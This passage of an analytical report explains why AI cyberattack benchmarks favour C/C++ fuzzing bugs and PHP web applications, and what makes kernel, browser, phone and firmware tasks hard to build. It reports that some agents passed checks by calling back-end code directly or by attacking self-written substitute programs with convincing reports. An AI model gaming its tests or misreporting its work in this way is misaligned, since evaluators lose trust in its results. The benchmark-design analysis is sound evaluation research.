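| Go | 74 | 3,180 | 5.2% |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | 4.3% |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | 3.8% |
| Python | 41 | 769 | 1.3% |

C and C++ account for 61% of these projects but 85% of the bugs. The bugs are therefore heavily skewed toward C and C++ before benchmark builders make any choices, though less so than in CyberGym.

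Part of the remaining difference comes from how OSS-Fuzz labels bugs. It automatically marks each one as either an ordinary bug or a vulnerability, and ARVO takes only the vulnerabilities. Shirai and colleagues report that about 23% of all the bugs are labeled vulnerabilities. The share is close to that average for C and C++, below 10% for Rust, and similarly low for Python. Many Rust and Python bugs are control-flow failures, such as failed assertions, where the program detects an error and stops. This can take a service offline, but it rarely lets an attacker do more.

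Go crashes are also harder to reproduce. In the median Go project, only about half of the crashes can be reproduced reliably, compared with 80% to 95% in most other languages and nearly 99% in Rust. Crashes that can't be reproduced reliably are unsuitable for benchmark tasks, because grading requires a reference solution that works consistently.

Java does not fit this explanation. About 46% of its bugs are labelled as vulnerabilities, the highest share of any language in the study. Multiplying each language's share by its bug count gives roughly 12,000 vulnerabilities in C and C++, 1,100 in Java and fewer than 270 in Rust. Nearly all the Java vulnerabilities are of medium severity, which makes them less attractive for a benchmark about serious attacks. But 1,100 candidates would be enough for a sizeable suite, and Jazzer could supply the success checks. Their absence from CyberGym is mostly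 a matter of choice, because CyberGym took most of its tasks from ARVO, which covers only C and C++.

### SEC-bench's funnel

SEC-bench starts from CVE records but still requires a sanitizer to confirm each bug. Lee and colleagues collected 38,201 records from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They kept the records with usable bug reports and adapted build files from OSS-Fuzz to prepare the projects. From these, they kept the records with a sanitizer report. AI agents then tried to build each program, trigger the bug and produce a working fix. The two counts marked "about" below are calculated from the agents' published success rates.

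| Stage | Vulnerabilities left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records collected | 38,201 | |
| Usable bug report | 4,836 | 12.7% |
| Candidate with a sanitizer report | 898 | 18.6% |
| Program builds | about 734 | 81.7% |
| Input triggers the bug | about 289 | 39.4% |
| Repair works | 200 | 69.2% |

Nearly 98% of the records dropped out before an agent tried to reproduce any bugs. The final 200 are about one in 190 of the original records. Each needed a detailed public report with sanitizer output and a bug that still occurs in a rebuilt program, and these requirements have little to do with how common or dangerous such bugs are.

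The last three stages also changed the mix of software. Bugs in the PHP interpreter and mruby fared very differently, even though an audit would label both projects the same way, as language interpreters written in C.

| | PHP interpreter | mruby |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 48 | 34 |
| Program built | 31 | 33 |
| Bug triggered | 3 | 26 |
| Fully verified | 2 | 21 |
| Share of the 898 candidates | 5.3% | 3.8% |
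| Share of the finished suite | 1.0% | 10.5% |

PHP started with more candidates than mruby but ended with a tenth as many tasks. Most of the dropped PHP candidates were lost when agents tried to trigger the bugs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to PHP's large, complex code and intricate bugs, and they credit mruby's success to consistent code and well-documented vulnerabilities. The executable compressor UPX also shrank, from 25 candidates to 3, partly because many of its bug reports lacked detailed steps. Another 183 candidates were in projects that have no tasks in the finished suite.

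AI agents verified the candidate bugs, and SEC-bench left out any they could not reproduce. It is therefore probably easier for AI agents than the full set of 898 candidates would have been. It was still hard for the models of the time, and the best agent tested succeeded on 18% of the tasks. The agents under test had to create a working input from a short description and a sanitizer report, while the verifying agents had the full bug report, which often came with a working input.

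SEC-bench has since grown to 300 vulnerabilities in 32 projects, according to *AgenticRepair* (2026), a paper on automated repair.

### Which bugs fuzzers reach

Fuzzing also affects which C and C++ bugs are available. A fuzz target typically receives one block of bytes, which suits a program that opens image files. The fuzzer can change a few bytes, run the program, and keep any change that reaches new code. A network server may require a greeting, a login and then commands in the right order, and a random change to the greeting ends the connection before the later code runs. To fuzz such a protocol, someone first has to write a target that sets up the earlier steps. Business logic flaws are even harder to find this way, since one may appear only when, for example, a customer cancels an order after receiving a refund.

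SEC-bench's contents fit this pattern, even though its builders started from CVE records. Only 3 of its 200 vulnerabilities are in network protocol libraries (two in libiec61850 and one in libmodbus, both for industrial equipment). Another 40 are in the language interpreters mruby, njs and PHP. Nearly all the rest are in software that reads or converts data such as images, audio, technical drawings and archives.

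Fuzzers also find some kinds of bugs more easily than others. Shirai and colleagues cite an evaluation of 13 fuzzers on more than 100 vulnerabilities that researchers planted in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers were most effective at finding memory corruption and resource-management errors, and less effective with errors in numerical calculations.

Easily reached bugs can hide deeper ones, because a sanitizer stops the program at the first fault. Mei and colleagues tried to put 177 old vulnerabilities back into a single version of GhostPDL, the code base of Ghostscript. They failed with 132, and in 63 of those cases a shallower bug stopped the program before the input reached the intended one. Putting so many bugs into one version exaggerates the effect, but it can happen on a smaller scale in any program with several bugs.

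Many of the crashes would be of little use to an attacker. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), which examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects, found that many threatened only availability. Few received CVE numbers, and those that did were mostly memory corruption bugs. ARVO includes only bugs that OSS-Fuzz labels security-related, but only 221 of its 6,138 vulnerabilities (3.6%) have a known CVE number. Most of CyberGym's bugs are also invalid reads rather than writes.

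Because CyberGym includes bugs without CVE numbers, its scores measure performance on a different population of bugs from the CVE records that a company's security team works through. A bug without a number may still be harmful. Developers often fix fuzzing bugs within days, so some may never have reached a released version, and nobody may have requested a number for others.

*AgenticRepair* also objects that CyberGym and ARVO run programs through fuzz targets that do not reflect how people use the software. A fuzz target may directly call a function that the real program calls only after checking its input. An attacker might then be unable to reach a bug that an agent triggers through the target. SEC-bench avoids this problem by running the normal program, which is one reason *AgenticRepair* chose it over CyberGym.

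Bugs that people find by reading code could balance the selection, but they take more work to turn into tasks. When Wang and colleagues added some to ExploitGym, the records didn't include inputs that trigger the bugs, so the team used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate them.

### The builders' reasons

The papers on these suites give two kinds of reason for choosing C and C++, and the first is importance. Lee and colleagues cite the languages' use in critical infrastructure and their susceptibility to memory errors. Mei and colleagues cite their widespread use and the impact of such bugs. CyberGym relies on the figures from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla for the share of severe vulnerabilities that are memory errors. Those figures are a good reason to test memory errors, but weaker support for testing them in open-source file parsers, because the three companies' best-known products are browsers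 and operating systems.

The other reason is that sanitizers are reliable and OSS-Fuzz has a large stock of bugs. This explains the suites' contents better than importance does, because builders choosing by importance would have had to include serious flaws that sanitizers miss, even if those tasks took more work to build.

Wang and colleagues name logic flaws, cryptographic weaknesses, and web and mobile applications as areas for future work. Lee and colleagues say that SEC-bench could expand to Java, Python, Go and Rust, which OSS-Fuzz already covers, by using tools made for those languages. They say that web applications, operating-system kernels and distributed systems would need new ways to verify bugs. SEC-bench's successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), covers two browser engines and the Linux kernel, where it still relies on sanitizers or similar debugging checks.

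## Why PHP and Python web applications supply most of the rest

CVE-Bench takes its tasks from CVE records instead of a fuzzing service, and its success checks do not depend on sanitizers, so it could include many more kinds of flaw than CyberGym. But 80% of its tasks involve applications written in PHP or Python. Its selection rules explain part of this, and much of the rest comes from the large share of CVE records that describe flaws in WordPress plugins.

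### CVE-Bench's selection rules

Zhu and colleagues looked for CVEs that met six conditions.

| Condition | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 | Everything outside a 45-day period, including the well-known flaws of earlier years |
| Critical severity (at least 9.0 out of 10) | More than nine in ten CVEs, at 2025 rates |
| Web application | Operating systems, browsers, phone software, firmware and most desktop programs |
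| Free and open source | Commercial products, paid plugins and hosted services |
| Not tied to one platform | Software that runs only on Windows, for example |
| Reproducible by the team | Flaws with too little public detail, and software that the team could not get to work |

The severity rule is very strict. Only 3,984 of the 48,185 CVEs published in 2025, about 8%, were critical, according to The Stack. The rule also changes the mix of weaknesses, because cross-site scripting, the most common web flaw, usually scores lower. According to WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026), which draws on a public database of WordPress flaws, 28% of cross-site scripting flaws are rated high or critical, compared with 80% of SQL injection flaws and 94% of flaws that let an attacker upload any kind of file.

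More than half of CVE-Bench's tasks (21 of 40) have a severity score of 9.8, which normally means an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without having an account or tricking anyone into clicking a link. Many web flaws are harder to exploit. For example, 57% of the WordPress flaws published in 2024 required an account on the site.

The web and open-source rules exclude all five products with the most CVEs in 2025: the Linux kernel, Windows 10, Android, Adobe Experience Manager and macOS. Four are operating systems, and Experience Manager is for running websites but is commercial.

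Open source also makes it easier to reproduce a flaw. When nobody had published a working attack, the team built one from the CVE description and any available fix. For the online-course plugin described earlier, they found the vulnerable page by reading the patch. Reading a patch is much harder with closed products, whose fixes usually arrive as compiled programs.

Zhu and colleagues do not say how many candidates each rule removed, but WordPress gives a rough idea. WPVulnerability counts 592 critical WordPress flaws in 2024, or about 73 in an average 45-day period, while CVE-Bench has 11. Some of the others were probably in paid plugins or impossible to reproduce. The suite's planned size may also have mattered, since the paper says CVE-Bench matches Cybench in size, an earlier capture-the-flag suite with 40 tasks. If the team stopped at 40 with eligible flaws left over, the order in which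 they worked through the flaws also affected the mix.

### Does a fixed date window avoid sampling bias?

Kang presented the fixed date range as a way to avoid sampling bias, and it does prevent hand-picking. It also lets anyone look up the CVEs from those dates and check what the team left out.

But CVEs aren't published at an even rate, so a short window can give an unusual mix. Six of CVE-Bench's eight Python tasks use CVEs published on the same day, 6 June 2024, and five of those six involve tools for building or running AI models. If the window had closed on 5 June, the suite would have had 26 tasks with only one in Python, or 4% instead of 20%.

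Casares (2026) explains in *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026* that flaws in the wider record also often appear in batches, for example when a research team releases the results of a large audit. His monthly counts for 2026 ranged from 751 in April to 1,908 in October. Flaws can also be published long after they are discovered. Two of CVE-Bench's WordPress tasks have CVE numbers from 2023, but their records appeared in May 2024.

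A longer window would smooth out these batches, but the other five rules would still exclude Windows-only software and commercial products.

### Why web applications are easy to rebuild

To reproduce a vulnerability, a team needs the exact version of the software that contained it. For open-source web applications, the team can often just download that version. WordPress's public plugin directory keeps old versions of many plugins, and package managers such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript can install a chosen version with one command.

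The rest of the set-up is also fairly standard. In CVE-Bench, 24 of the 40 applications have a login page and a separate database, so a similar arrangement of containers works for many of them. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a standard set-up makes CVEs easier to rebuild. AI agents tried to rebuild CVEs published between May and December 2025, and their success rate was 6% higher for tasks with two containers than for tasks with one, even though two containers sound more complicated. Most of the two-container tasks (83%) were a web application and a database, while the single-container tasks included many unusual set-ups, such as memory bugs in C and C++.

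Many web attacks also leave evidence that a program can check, such as a new file, a changed database row or particular text in the server's response. Luo and colleagues verified 69.5% of their cross-site scripting reproductions, a high rate they attribute to only having to inspect the response. SQL injection was harder because they wanted each attack to pass through the whole application, from the web page to the database. After repeated failures, the agents often called the back-end code directly instead. A task built that way may pass its own test without showing that a visitor to the site could carry out the attack.

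Convenience does not explain why PHP is so far ahead of other web languages. JavaScript had the highest success rate of any language in Luo and colleagues' test (65.3%), which they credit to npm. Yet CVE-Bench has only two tasks in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and none in JavaScript itself. PHP was also the most common language in Luo and colleagues' sample, which they attribute to the number of flaws in WordPress plugins.

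The work of building tasks may add to the lead. At 5 to 24 person-hours each, 40 tasks take 200 to 960 hours, or roughly five weeks to six months of full-time work for one person. This gives a team a reason to stay with familiar software. Once it has a WordPress site, a database and a grading program that work together, it can reuse most of them for the next plugin, but it would have to start again for a new kind of application.

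### How WordPress came to fill the CVE record

The CVE Program authorizes organizations called numbering authorities to assign CVE numbers. Many are software companies that number flaws in their own products. WordPress is unusual because security companies number the flaws in thousands of plugins written by other developers. Wordfence (2025) names itself, Patchstack and WPScan as the three main authorities for WordPress, and says nearly all WordPress flaws with a CVE number go through one of them.

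Wordfence and Patchstack gained the authority to assign CVE numbers in June 2021. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) describes 2021 as perhaps the most pivotal year for the growth of the CVE record. Casares counted 1,022 WordPress flaws in 2020, 5,585 in 2022 and 11,485 in 2025, but warns that the increase does not necessarily mean the code got worse. More people were looking for flaws, some of them for bug bounties, and more organizations could assign numbers.

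In 2025, Patchstack assigned 7,007 CVE numbers, more than any other authority, while Microsoft ranked sixth. Patchstack and Wordfence together assigned 10,474, or 21.7% of all CVEs that year, according to Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026). Microsoft, Google and Apple together assigned 1,976, or 4.1%.

Nearly all the flaws that Patchstack and Wordfence assign CVE numbers to are in PHP web applications, and many of the plugins are free and open source. These flaws can therefore meet several of CVE-Bench's rules, while most flaws in operating systems and commercial products cannot. A team that applied these rules to the CVE record would select many PHP flaws even if it had no preference for PHP.

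The same influence shows in the types of weakness. The top four in MITRE's latest annual ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (December 2025), are all common in web applications. The counts below come from Helme's *XSS ranked 1 top threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, and the shares are out of the 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025 that MITRE analysed.

| Rank | Weakness | CVE records | Share |
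|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-site scripting | 7,303 | 18.7% |
| 2 | SQL injection | 3,758 | 9.6% |
| 3 | Cross-site request forgery, where another site makes a logged-in visitor's browser send an unwanted request | 1,682 | 4.3% |
| 4 | Missing authorization | 2,190 | 5.6% |

"Most dangerous" is a slightly misleading title, because the ranking depends heavily on how often people report each weakness. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

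score = 100 × frequency × severity

MITRE rescales frequency and severity so that the lowest value of each becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Cross-site scripting is the most frequent weakness, so its frequency is 1. SQL injection's is about 3,758 / 7,303, or 0.51. Even with the highest possible severity, SQL injection could score no more than about 51, and cross-site scripting would still rank above it with a severity of only 0.52.

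The habits of one numbering authority can also affect the list. MITRE found that the authority with the most records under review often gave a flaw both a specific CWE label and the broader label above it. This inflated the totals for the broad labels so much that MITRE removed those labels from the authority's records before calculating the ranking.

### The record changed again in 2026

The number of CVEs roughly doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with CVE.ICU's 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

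WordPress flaws increased much more slowly. Casares had counted 12,120 by 21 November, only 5.5% more than in all of 2025. As a share of the overall totals, his counts fell from about 24% in 2025 to about 12% in 2026. These shares are approximate because the WordPress database does not match CVE records one to one. Still, a team that applied CVE-Bench's rules to a window in late 2026 would probably start with a different mix of software.

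WordPress would still supply enough tasks. WPVulnerability counts 1,158 critical flaws from January to November 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2024.

Python's share may also change as people find more flaws in AI software. Six of CVE-Bench's eight Python tasks involve AI tools. Luo and colleagues noticed that AI software accounted for a growing proportion of flaws in 2025, and such flaws make up 10% of LiveCVEBench, their suite of 190 repair tasks. They say existing benchmarks lack this category, but CVE-Bench already had seven tasks that its team classed as AI or machine learning.

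### Records, installations and harm

A CVE number doesn't show how many people use the affected software. Casares attributes 91% of the flaws in his database to plugins and only 1.5% to the WordPress core. But every WordPress site runs the core, while a plugin may be on a few hundred sites or several million. One flaw in the core can therefore matter more than hundreds of flaws in obscure plugins.

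Policies for assigning CVE numbers also affect the totals. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026. The team can assign a number to every bug fix that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, and this broad definition partly explains the kernel's high count. Some entries are not vulnerabilities. Jericho cites 311 disclosures from 2025 that VulnDB, a commercial database, classed as "not a vulnerability".

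Even organizations that specialize in the same software get different totals. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) counts 8,223 WordPress flaws for 2024, while Casares counts 8,839. Wordfence usually counts each CVE once, and notes that other companies may count it again for every product it affects.

Severity scores do not fill this gap, because they describe how bad a flaw would be on a site that has it, not how many sites have it or whether anyone attacks them. The most common weaknesses are also not always the ones attackers use most. MITRE's list links cross-site scripting to 7 CVEs with known attacks, but it links operating-system command injection, which ranks ninth, to 20.

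### Popular applications and demonstration projects

The software in CVE-Bench varies widely in importance. WordPress runs a large part of the web, PrestaShop runs online shops, and companies use Zabbix to monitor their networks. But four of the tasks (stock, Online Medicine Ordering, Billing System and Payroll System) involve small example programs of the kind students download from tutorial sites, and few organizations are likely to depend on these programs.

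These programs satisfy every selection rule because each has a CVE with a critical score, the code is free, and a simple PHP application with a database is easy to put in containers. They are probably also easier to attack than the rest of the suite, since their code is small and has had little professional review. Zhu and colleagues describe three successful attacks in detail, and two are on these programs. One is AutoGPT's login to the payroll system, mentioned earlier, and the other is on the billing system.

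In the billing-system attack, a team of agents used sqlmap, a standard program that finds and exploits SQL injections automatically. Sqlmap found the weakness, but the agents then tried 12 attacks of their own and all failed. They succeeded when they returned to sqlmap and used it to extract the whole database. The benchmark correctly records a success, but sqlmap, which any attacker can download, did most of the technical work.

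Four tasks are worth 10 percentage points on a 40-task suite, and the best agent in the original paper solved only 13% of the tasks without a description of the flaw. The demonstration projects also make up three of the nine tasks in which the team's own attack reads a database, so a high score in that category could depend partly on software that almost nobody uses.

### Vulhub and the missing Java servers

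Vulhub is a public collection of vulnerable programs in containers, mainly for security professionals who want to study or practise known attacks. Its contributors add flaws from many years, often well-known ones, and a user can usually start an entry with a single command. The collection includes PHP applications such as Drupal and Python frameworks such as Django, but it also has many Java servers and frameworks, among them Apache Struts, Tomcat, Spring and Oracle's WebLogic. AI researchers have also used targets from Vulhub to test PentestAgent, a 2024 system for automated penetration testing.

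Vulhub shows that builders can put Java enterprise software in containers. CVE-Bench has only one Java task, in the data-processing service Genie, probably in part because it draws its CVEs from a short window. But a collection of famous flaws includes many with exploit guides online, so an agent that succeeds may be repeating an attack from its training data.

Larger Java systems are still harder to rebuild than a typical PHP site. A business application may need a search engine, a message queue and several other services, all in compatible versions and able to connect to each other. In Luo and colleagues' test, tasks with three or four containers had a success rate 10% lower than tasks with one. One of their examples combines Spring Boot, a Java framework, with the search engine Elasticsearch and its dashboard, Kibana. Many other Java products are commercial, so CVE-Bench excludes them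 however easy they are to run.

### .NET and hosted services

CVE-Bench has no tasks in .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications. Older .NET applications run only on Windows, as do Microsoft's Exchange mail server and SharePoint document system. Most benchmark containers use Linux, so they cannot run these programs as they are. Exchange and SharePoint are also closed source. Newer versions of .NET do run on Linux, so benchmark builders could look for open-source applications that use them, but they would have far fewer CVEs to choose from than in PHP.

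Hosted services, such as online email or payroll systems, are harder to include. The company keeps the software on its own servers, so a researcher cannot download an older version with a known flaw. The company can also fix a flaw without customers having to update anything, so the flaw may never receive a CVE number. Testing an agent on the live service would mean attacking a real company and possibly exposing its customers' data.

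Even software that was once available can disappear. Of the reproductions that Luo and colleagues rejected, 94 used a mock-up instead of the real program. In 42 of these, the agents could not get the original because its repository had been deleted or the software was now behind a paywall.

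## Why kernels, browsers, phones, firmware and closed-source products are scarce

Benchmark builders could package most of the missing software types. Linux kernels and browsers mainly take more work and computing power, while Windows and other commercial products raise licensing problems. There are only a few targets, mostly hosted services, that nobody but their owners could package.

| Software type | Hardest step | Main obstacle |
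|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Running a separate kernel for each task and checking what the attack achieved | Cost |
| Browser | Building old versions and finding inputs that trigger the bugs | Cost, and private test cases |
| Android phone | Reproducing the manufacturer's drivers and hardware | Cost for the shared software, closed code and special hardware for the rest |
| iPhone | Running an old version of iOS | Technical locks and licences |
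| Device firmware | Starting the software without the device | Cost, and missing files for some models |
| Closed-source products | Obtaining and sharing an old version | Licences |
| Hosted services | Obtaining any copy at all | Impossible without the operator |

Automated collections leave out many of the same types. For example, before their agents tried to rebuild anything, Luo and colleagues removed CVEs in software that could not run in Linux containers.

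### Kernels need their own virtual machines

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what other programs may do. Containers use their host's kernel, so they can't supply an old, vulnerable one. Attacking the shared kernel would also put the host at risk, and a failed attempt could crash every other task on it. Each kernel task therefore needs a virtual machine.

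ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, has 193 Linux kernel tasks and starts a new virtual machine each time an agent connects to one. The agent's program runs in that machine with few permissions and must obtain a secret value from a separate disk. Linux can let an ordinary user act as administrator within an isolated area called a user namespace. This limited administrator can't open the disk, so an agent can't pass just by creating a namespace.

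Two Google projects, syzbot and kernelCTF, supplied the bugs. Syzbot continuously fuzzes kernels, and its reports include a ready-built kernel, the build settings and a small C program that triggers the bug. KernelCTF collects working exploits and explanations from researchers. Because those exploits would give away the answer, people and AI agents cut each one down to a program that only triggers the bug. The Linux kernel therefore has an equivalent of OSS-Fuzz, which helps explain why it already has a fairly large suite. The Windows and macOS kernels appear to have no comparable public collection.

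Kernel bugs are still hard to reproduce. Many depend on the timing of events, and a different version or build setting can change the kernel's behaviour enough that an attack no longer works.

The success check is also harder to design, because many faults can crash a kernel but an attacker usually wants control of the computer. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built KEX-bench around this difference in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. It has 45 tasks based on 20 Linux and 20 Windows CVEs. Each task requires one specific effect that could be a step towards control.

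| Effect the agent must achieve | How KEX-bench checks it |
|---|---|
| Learn where the Linux kernel is in memory | Compares the agent's answer with the true address |
| Redirect the Linux kernel to a chosen address | Looks in the kernel's log for a fault at exactly that address |
| Read Linux kernel memory | Plants random values in memory and asks for one of them |
| Overwrite Linux kernel memory | Looks for a chosen value in specially monitored memory |
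| Write to any address in the Windows kernel | Uses a debugger to look for a chosen value at a chosen address |

The targets change between runs, so an agent can't pass by copying addresses or values from a published exploit. Jang and colleagues tested the Linux checks with four working exploits and 104 cases that should not pass, including fake success messages and programs that only trigger the bug. The checks gave the right result in all 324 runs, three for each exploit or case. They did not test the Windows check in a similar way.

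The team built the tasks by hand, then tested whether an AI agent could have built them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 existing exploits for 16 of the Linux CVEs, from which people had built 20 tasks. The agent reproduced nine of those 20 tasks and built seven other valid ones that people had not chosen. Its main weakness was that it often settled on one effect without considering whether another would be easier to check. Automation could therefore reduce the work of building kernel tasks, but people would still need to choose among them.

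### Browsers are large and have several layers of defence

Even V8, which is only one component of Chrome, takes a lot of storage to benchmark. ExploitBench has a separate container image of about 80 GB for each of its 41 V8 bugs, or roughly 3.3 TB in total if the images share no data. Each image contains the source code, five builds of the vulnerable version and four of the patched one. The checks need different builds; for example, one records which lines of code ran, and others include a sanitizer. ExploitBench also keeps every component at its version from the original build date, so that a rebuild years later should behave the same way.

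Finding an input that triggers the bug can also be hard, because the test cases from Google's browser fuzzer are private. Wang and colleagues instead used the small tests that V8's developers often add when they fix a bug to make sure it does not return. For bugs that people had reported, the team used files attached to the reports.

This produced 403 candidates. The team built the vulnerable version of V8 for each one, ran the input and kept the 185 (46%) they could validate. The selection favours bugs whose fix included a test or whose reporter attached a file. It also contains only recent bugs, because the team wanted versions in which V8's heap sandbox was on by default. The sandbox limits what an attacker can reach after corrupting V8's memory.

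Whether a bug gets into the suite can also depend on the build used to test it. In one case, the triggering input crashed a debugging build of V8 but produced only a harmless error message in the normal build. GPT-5.4 still worked out how to exploit the bug in the normal build, with the standard defences off. The team would have missed this bug if they had accepted only inputs that crashed the normal build.

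Some V8 bugs rarely cause a crash in any build. V8 compiles frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a page runs. A mistake in this step can produce the wrong code without an immediate memory error, so a sanitizer will usually miss it.

Lee and Brumley check the later stages of an attack with code they added to V8. One check puts a random number in memory that JavaScript should not be able to reach, and the agent's code has to read it. The checks run three times with new values. In the main experiment, these repeated runs ruled out 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. The checks work only in V8, so another browser engine would need its own.

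### What V8 tests leave out

ExploitGym and ExploitBench run V8 in d8, a small command-line program for testing JavaScript, without the rest of Chrome. Unlike a web page, d8 has built-in functions for reading files and running system commands. Wang and colleagues removed them because an agent could have used them to get the secret value without exploiting anything.

In Chrome, a web page runs in a separate process with very limited access to the computer. An attacker who corrupts V8's memory has to get past the heap sandbox and then escape from this process. Escaping the process usually requires another bug, elsewhere in the browser or in the operating system. ExploitBench leaves the heap sandbox on, and ExploitGym can test with it on or off, but d8 by itself does not run inside such a restricted process. Code execution in d8 is therefore only part of an attack on a Chrome user.

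Lee and Brumley also say they don't test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure of the browser version, or whether it can avoid security software and stay on the computer afterwards.

V8 tests also leave out the code that draws pages, plays video and handles network connections, as well as the rules that stop one website from reading another's data. A flaw in those rules could expose someone's email even if the attacker never ran code outside the browser. SEC-bench Pro adds SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, which is also only one part of a browser.

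CVE records are a poor starting point for testing a full attack, because each record covers only one vulnerability. A benchmark builder would have to find versions of the browser and operating system that contain all the necessary bugs, then show that the bugs work together. This is possible because most of Chrome's code is open source, but it would take much more work than building a V8 task.

### Android apps and the Android kernel

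An emulator, which imitates a phone in software, is enough to test many Android apps. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used emulators to test agents on 13 open-source apps, including Home Assistant, which controls household devices. The agents attack either through a malicious app on the same phone or remotely, with an ordinary account on the app's server.

Writing the success checks required knowing each app well. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. One agent discovered that any app on the phone could send Home Assistant a false location. Nothing crashes in this attack, so the check tests whether the location stored on the server has changed.

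The team wrote 495 checks, an average of 38 per app. Of these, 81 tested general rules, such as that an app should not crash or leak a planted secret. None of the 81 detected an attack. All 124 successful runs broke a rule specific to the app, so a builder who relied on general checks would have recorded no successes.

On MobileCybench, the best agent with only the compiled app (OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol) succeeded against 7 of the 13 apps when acting as a malicious app, and against 2 of 12 when acting as a remote attacker, with two attempts at each. But the benchmark mainly tests whether agents can find new flaws, and building and running it revealed 23 of them. There seems to be no comparable suite of already known vulnerabilities in phone apps.

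The Android kernel is based on Linux, but many Linux exploits won't work on a phone because Android blocks ordinary apps from using the functions those exploits need. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested how many Linux kernel bugs an Android app could reach. It started with 152 CVEs that had passed automatic relevance checks and ran the affected kernels on Cuttlefish, a virtual Android device. An AI agent, which could try up to three kernel versions per bug, triggered 38 of the bugs (25%) from an ordinary app and turned 17 of those into exploits that gained full administrator rights.

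The virtual device was a good substitute for a real phone. Twelve of 14 trials succeeded after agents adapted the exploits to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. Successful exploits cost a median of $321 and took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time, which is manageable. Shehada and Qian did not publish the work as a benchmark, but it shows that someone could build one for this part of Android.

Only 3 of the 17 exploited bugs appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study period, so a benchmark builder who selected bugs from those bulletins would have missed most of the ones that agents could exploit.

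### Phone hardware, radio processors and iPhones

*Aftershock* covers only the core kernel, which phones from different manufacturers share. Manufacturers add their own drivers for parts such as cameras and graphics chips. These drivers are often closed source, and a virtual device can't run them normally without the matching chip.

Emulators can also lack parts of the system that a phone uses before Android starts. *Breaking Android with AI* (2025), a study of attack scripts written by language models, used the Genymotion emulator. The emulator had no fastboot interface, which lets a computer install system software on a phone, and no recovery partition, which holds a small separate system for repairs and updates. Testing attacks on these parts would require a different emulator or a real phone.

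Real phones are also hard to use in benchmarks. Many block the installation of older system software because it would bring back flaws that the manufacturer has fixed, but a benchmark builder needs those older versions. A phone can also run only one benchmark task at a time, and a failed attack may leave it unable to start.

A phone's radio processor, or baseband, is even harder to benchmark. It handles the mobile network and runs its own closed software. Attacking it realistically requires equipment that imitates a mobile network. Transmitting on mobile frequencies generally requires a licence, so testers usually work in a shielded room or over a cable. There appears to be no AI benchmark for radio processors.

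iPhones combine many of these problems. Much of iOS is closed source, and an iPhone normally installs only versions that Apple currently approves. Apple's simulator lets developers run apps on a Mac, but it does not include the iPhone's kernel. Some researchers can pay for access to virtual iPhones, but a benchmark team could not freely share copies of iOS. There also appears to be no public suite of known iOS vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues list iOS, Android and Windows among the targets that ExploitGym does not cover.

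### Running firmware without the device

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a router or security camera. Copies are often easy to find because manufacturers offer them as updates. *FirmPilot* (2026), a paper on running firmware automatically, used a research collection with records of 10,913 firmware packages, of which 10,033 (about 92%) were still available from the recorded manufacturer or archive sites.

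The harder part is running the firmware on an ordinary computer, which researchers call rehosting. Many devices use a different type of processor, so an emulator has to translate the instructions. The software may also need other parts of the device. For example, a router's web server might stop immediately because it can't read its settings from the router's memory chip. Someone then has to write code that supplies plausible settings instead.

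*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce firmware vulnerabilities on their own. It used 30 CVEs in routers, cameras and other connected devices from 14 manufacturers. Given only the CVE number, an agent had to find and unpack the right firmware, start the vulnerable program and trigger the flaw. Five models each had three attempts at every CVE. Out of 150 combinations of model and CVE, the agents got the real program running in 11 and triggered the flaw in 8 (5.3%). Those eight successes involved only five of the CVEs.

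The five successes suggest which devices a builder should try first. One was a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test computer, so its code needed no translation. Another was a MikroTik router, whose operating system is also available as a ready-made virtual machine. Only GLM-5.2 ran the other three, which were from D-Link and Tenda, and it did so by writing replacements for the missing device functions.

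He and colleagues also recorded the main reasons for failure across all 450 attempts.

| Reason for failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a substitute instead of the real firmware | 204 | 45.3% |
| Found the program but could not run it properly | 93 | 20.7% |
| Could not obtain the right firmware | 75 | 16.7% |
| Could not unpack the firmware correctly | 36 | 8.0% |
| Had a problem with the test environment | 15 | 3.3% |

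The agent most often failed by writing its own small program with a similar flaw and attacking that instead of the real firmware. The resulting reports could look convincing, so running or attacking anything else earned no credit.

Some of the failures were avoidable. For one Xiaomi CVE, the agent treated the firmware as unavailable in 14 of 15 attempts, but in the other it found the firmware on Xiaomi's download server. Encryption was a more serious obstacle. Several D-Link devices required a special decryption tool or a key recovered from a related model, and most agents did not identify this requirement.

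The 5.3% success rate probably understates what a benchmark builder could achieve. A builder has to get each device running only once and can then give every agent a working copy. But the 30 CVEs were probably easier than most, because He and colleagues chose only flaws with available firmware and detailed public information.

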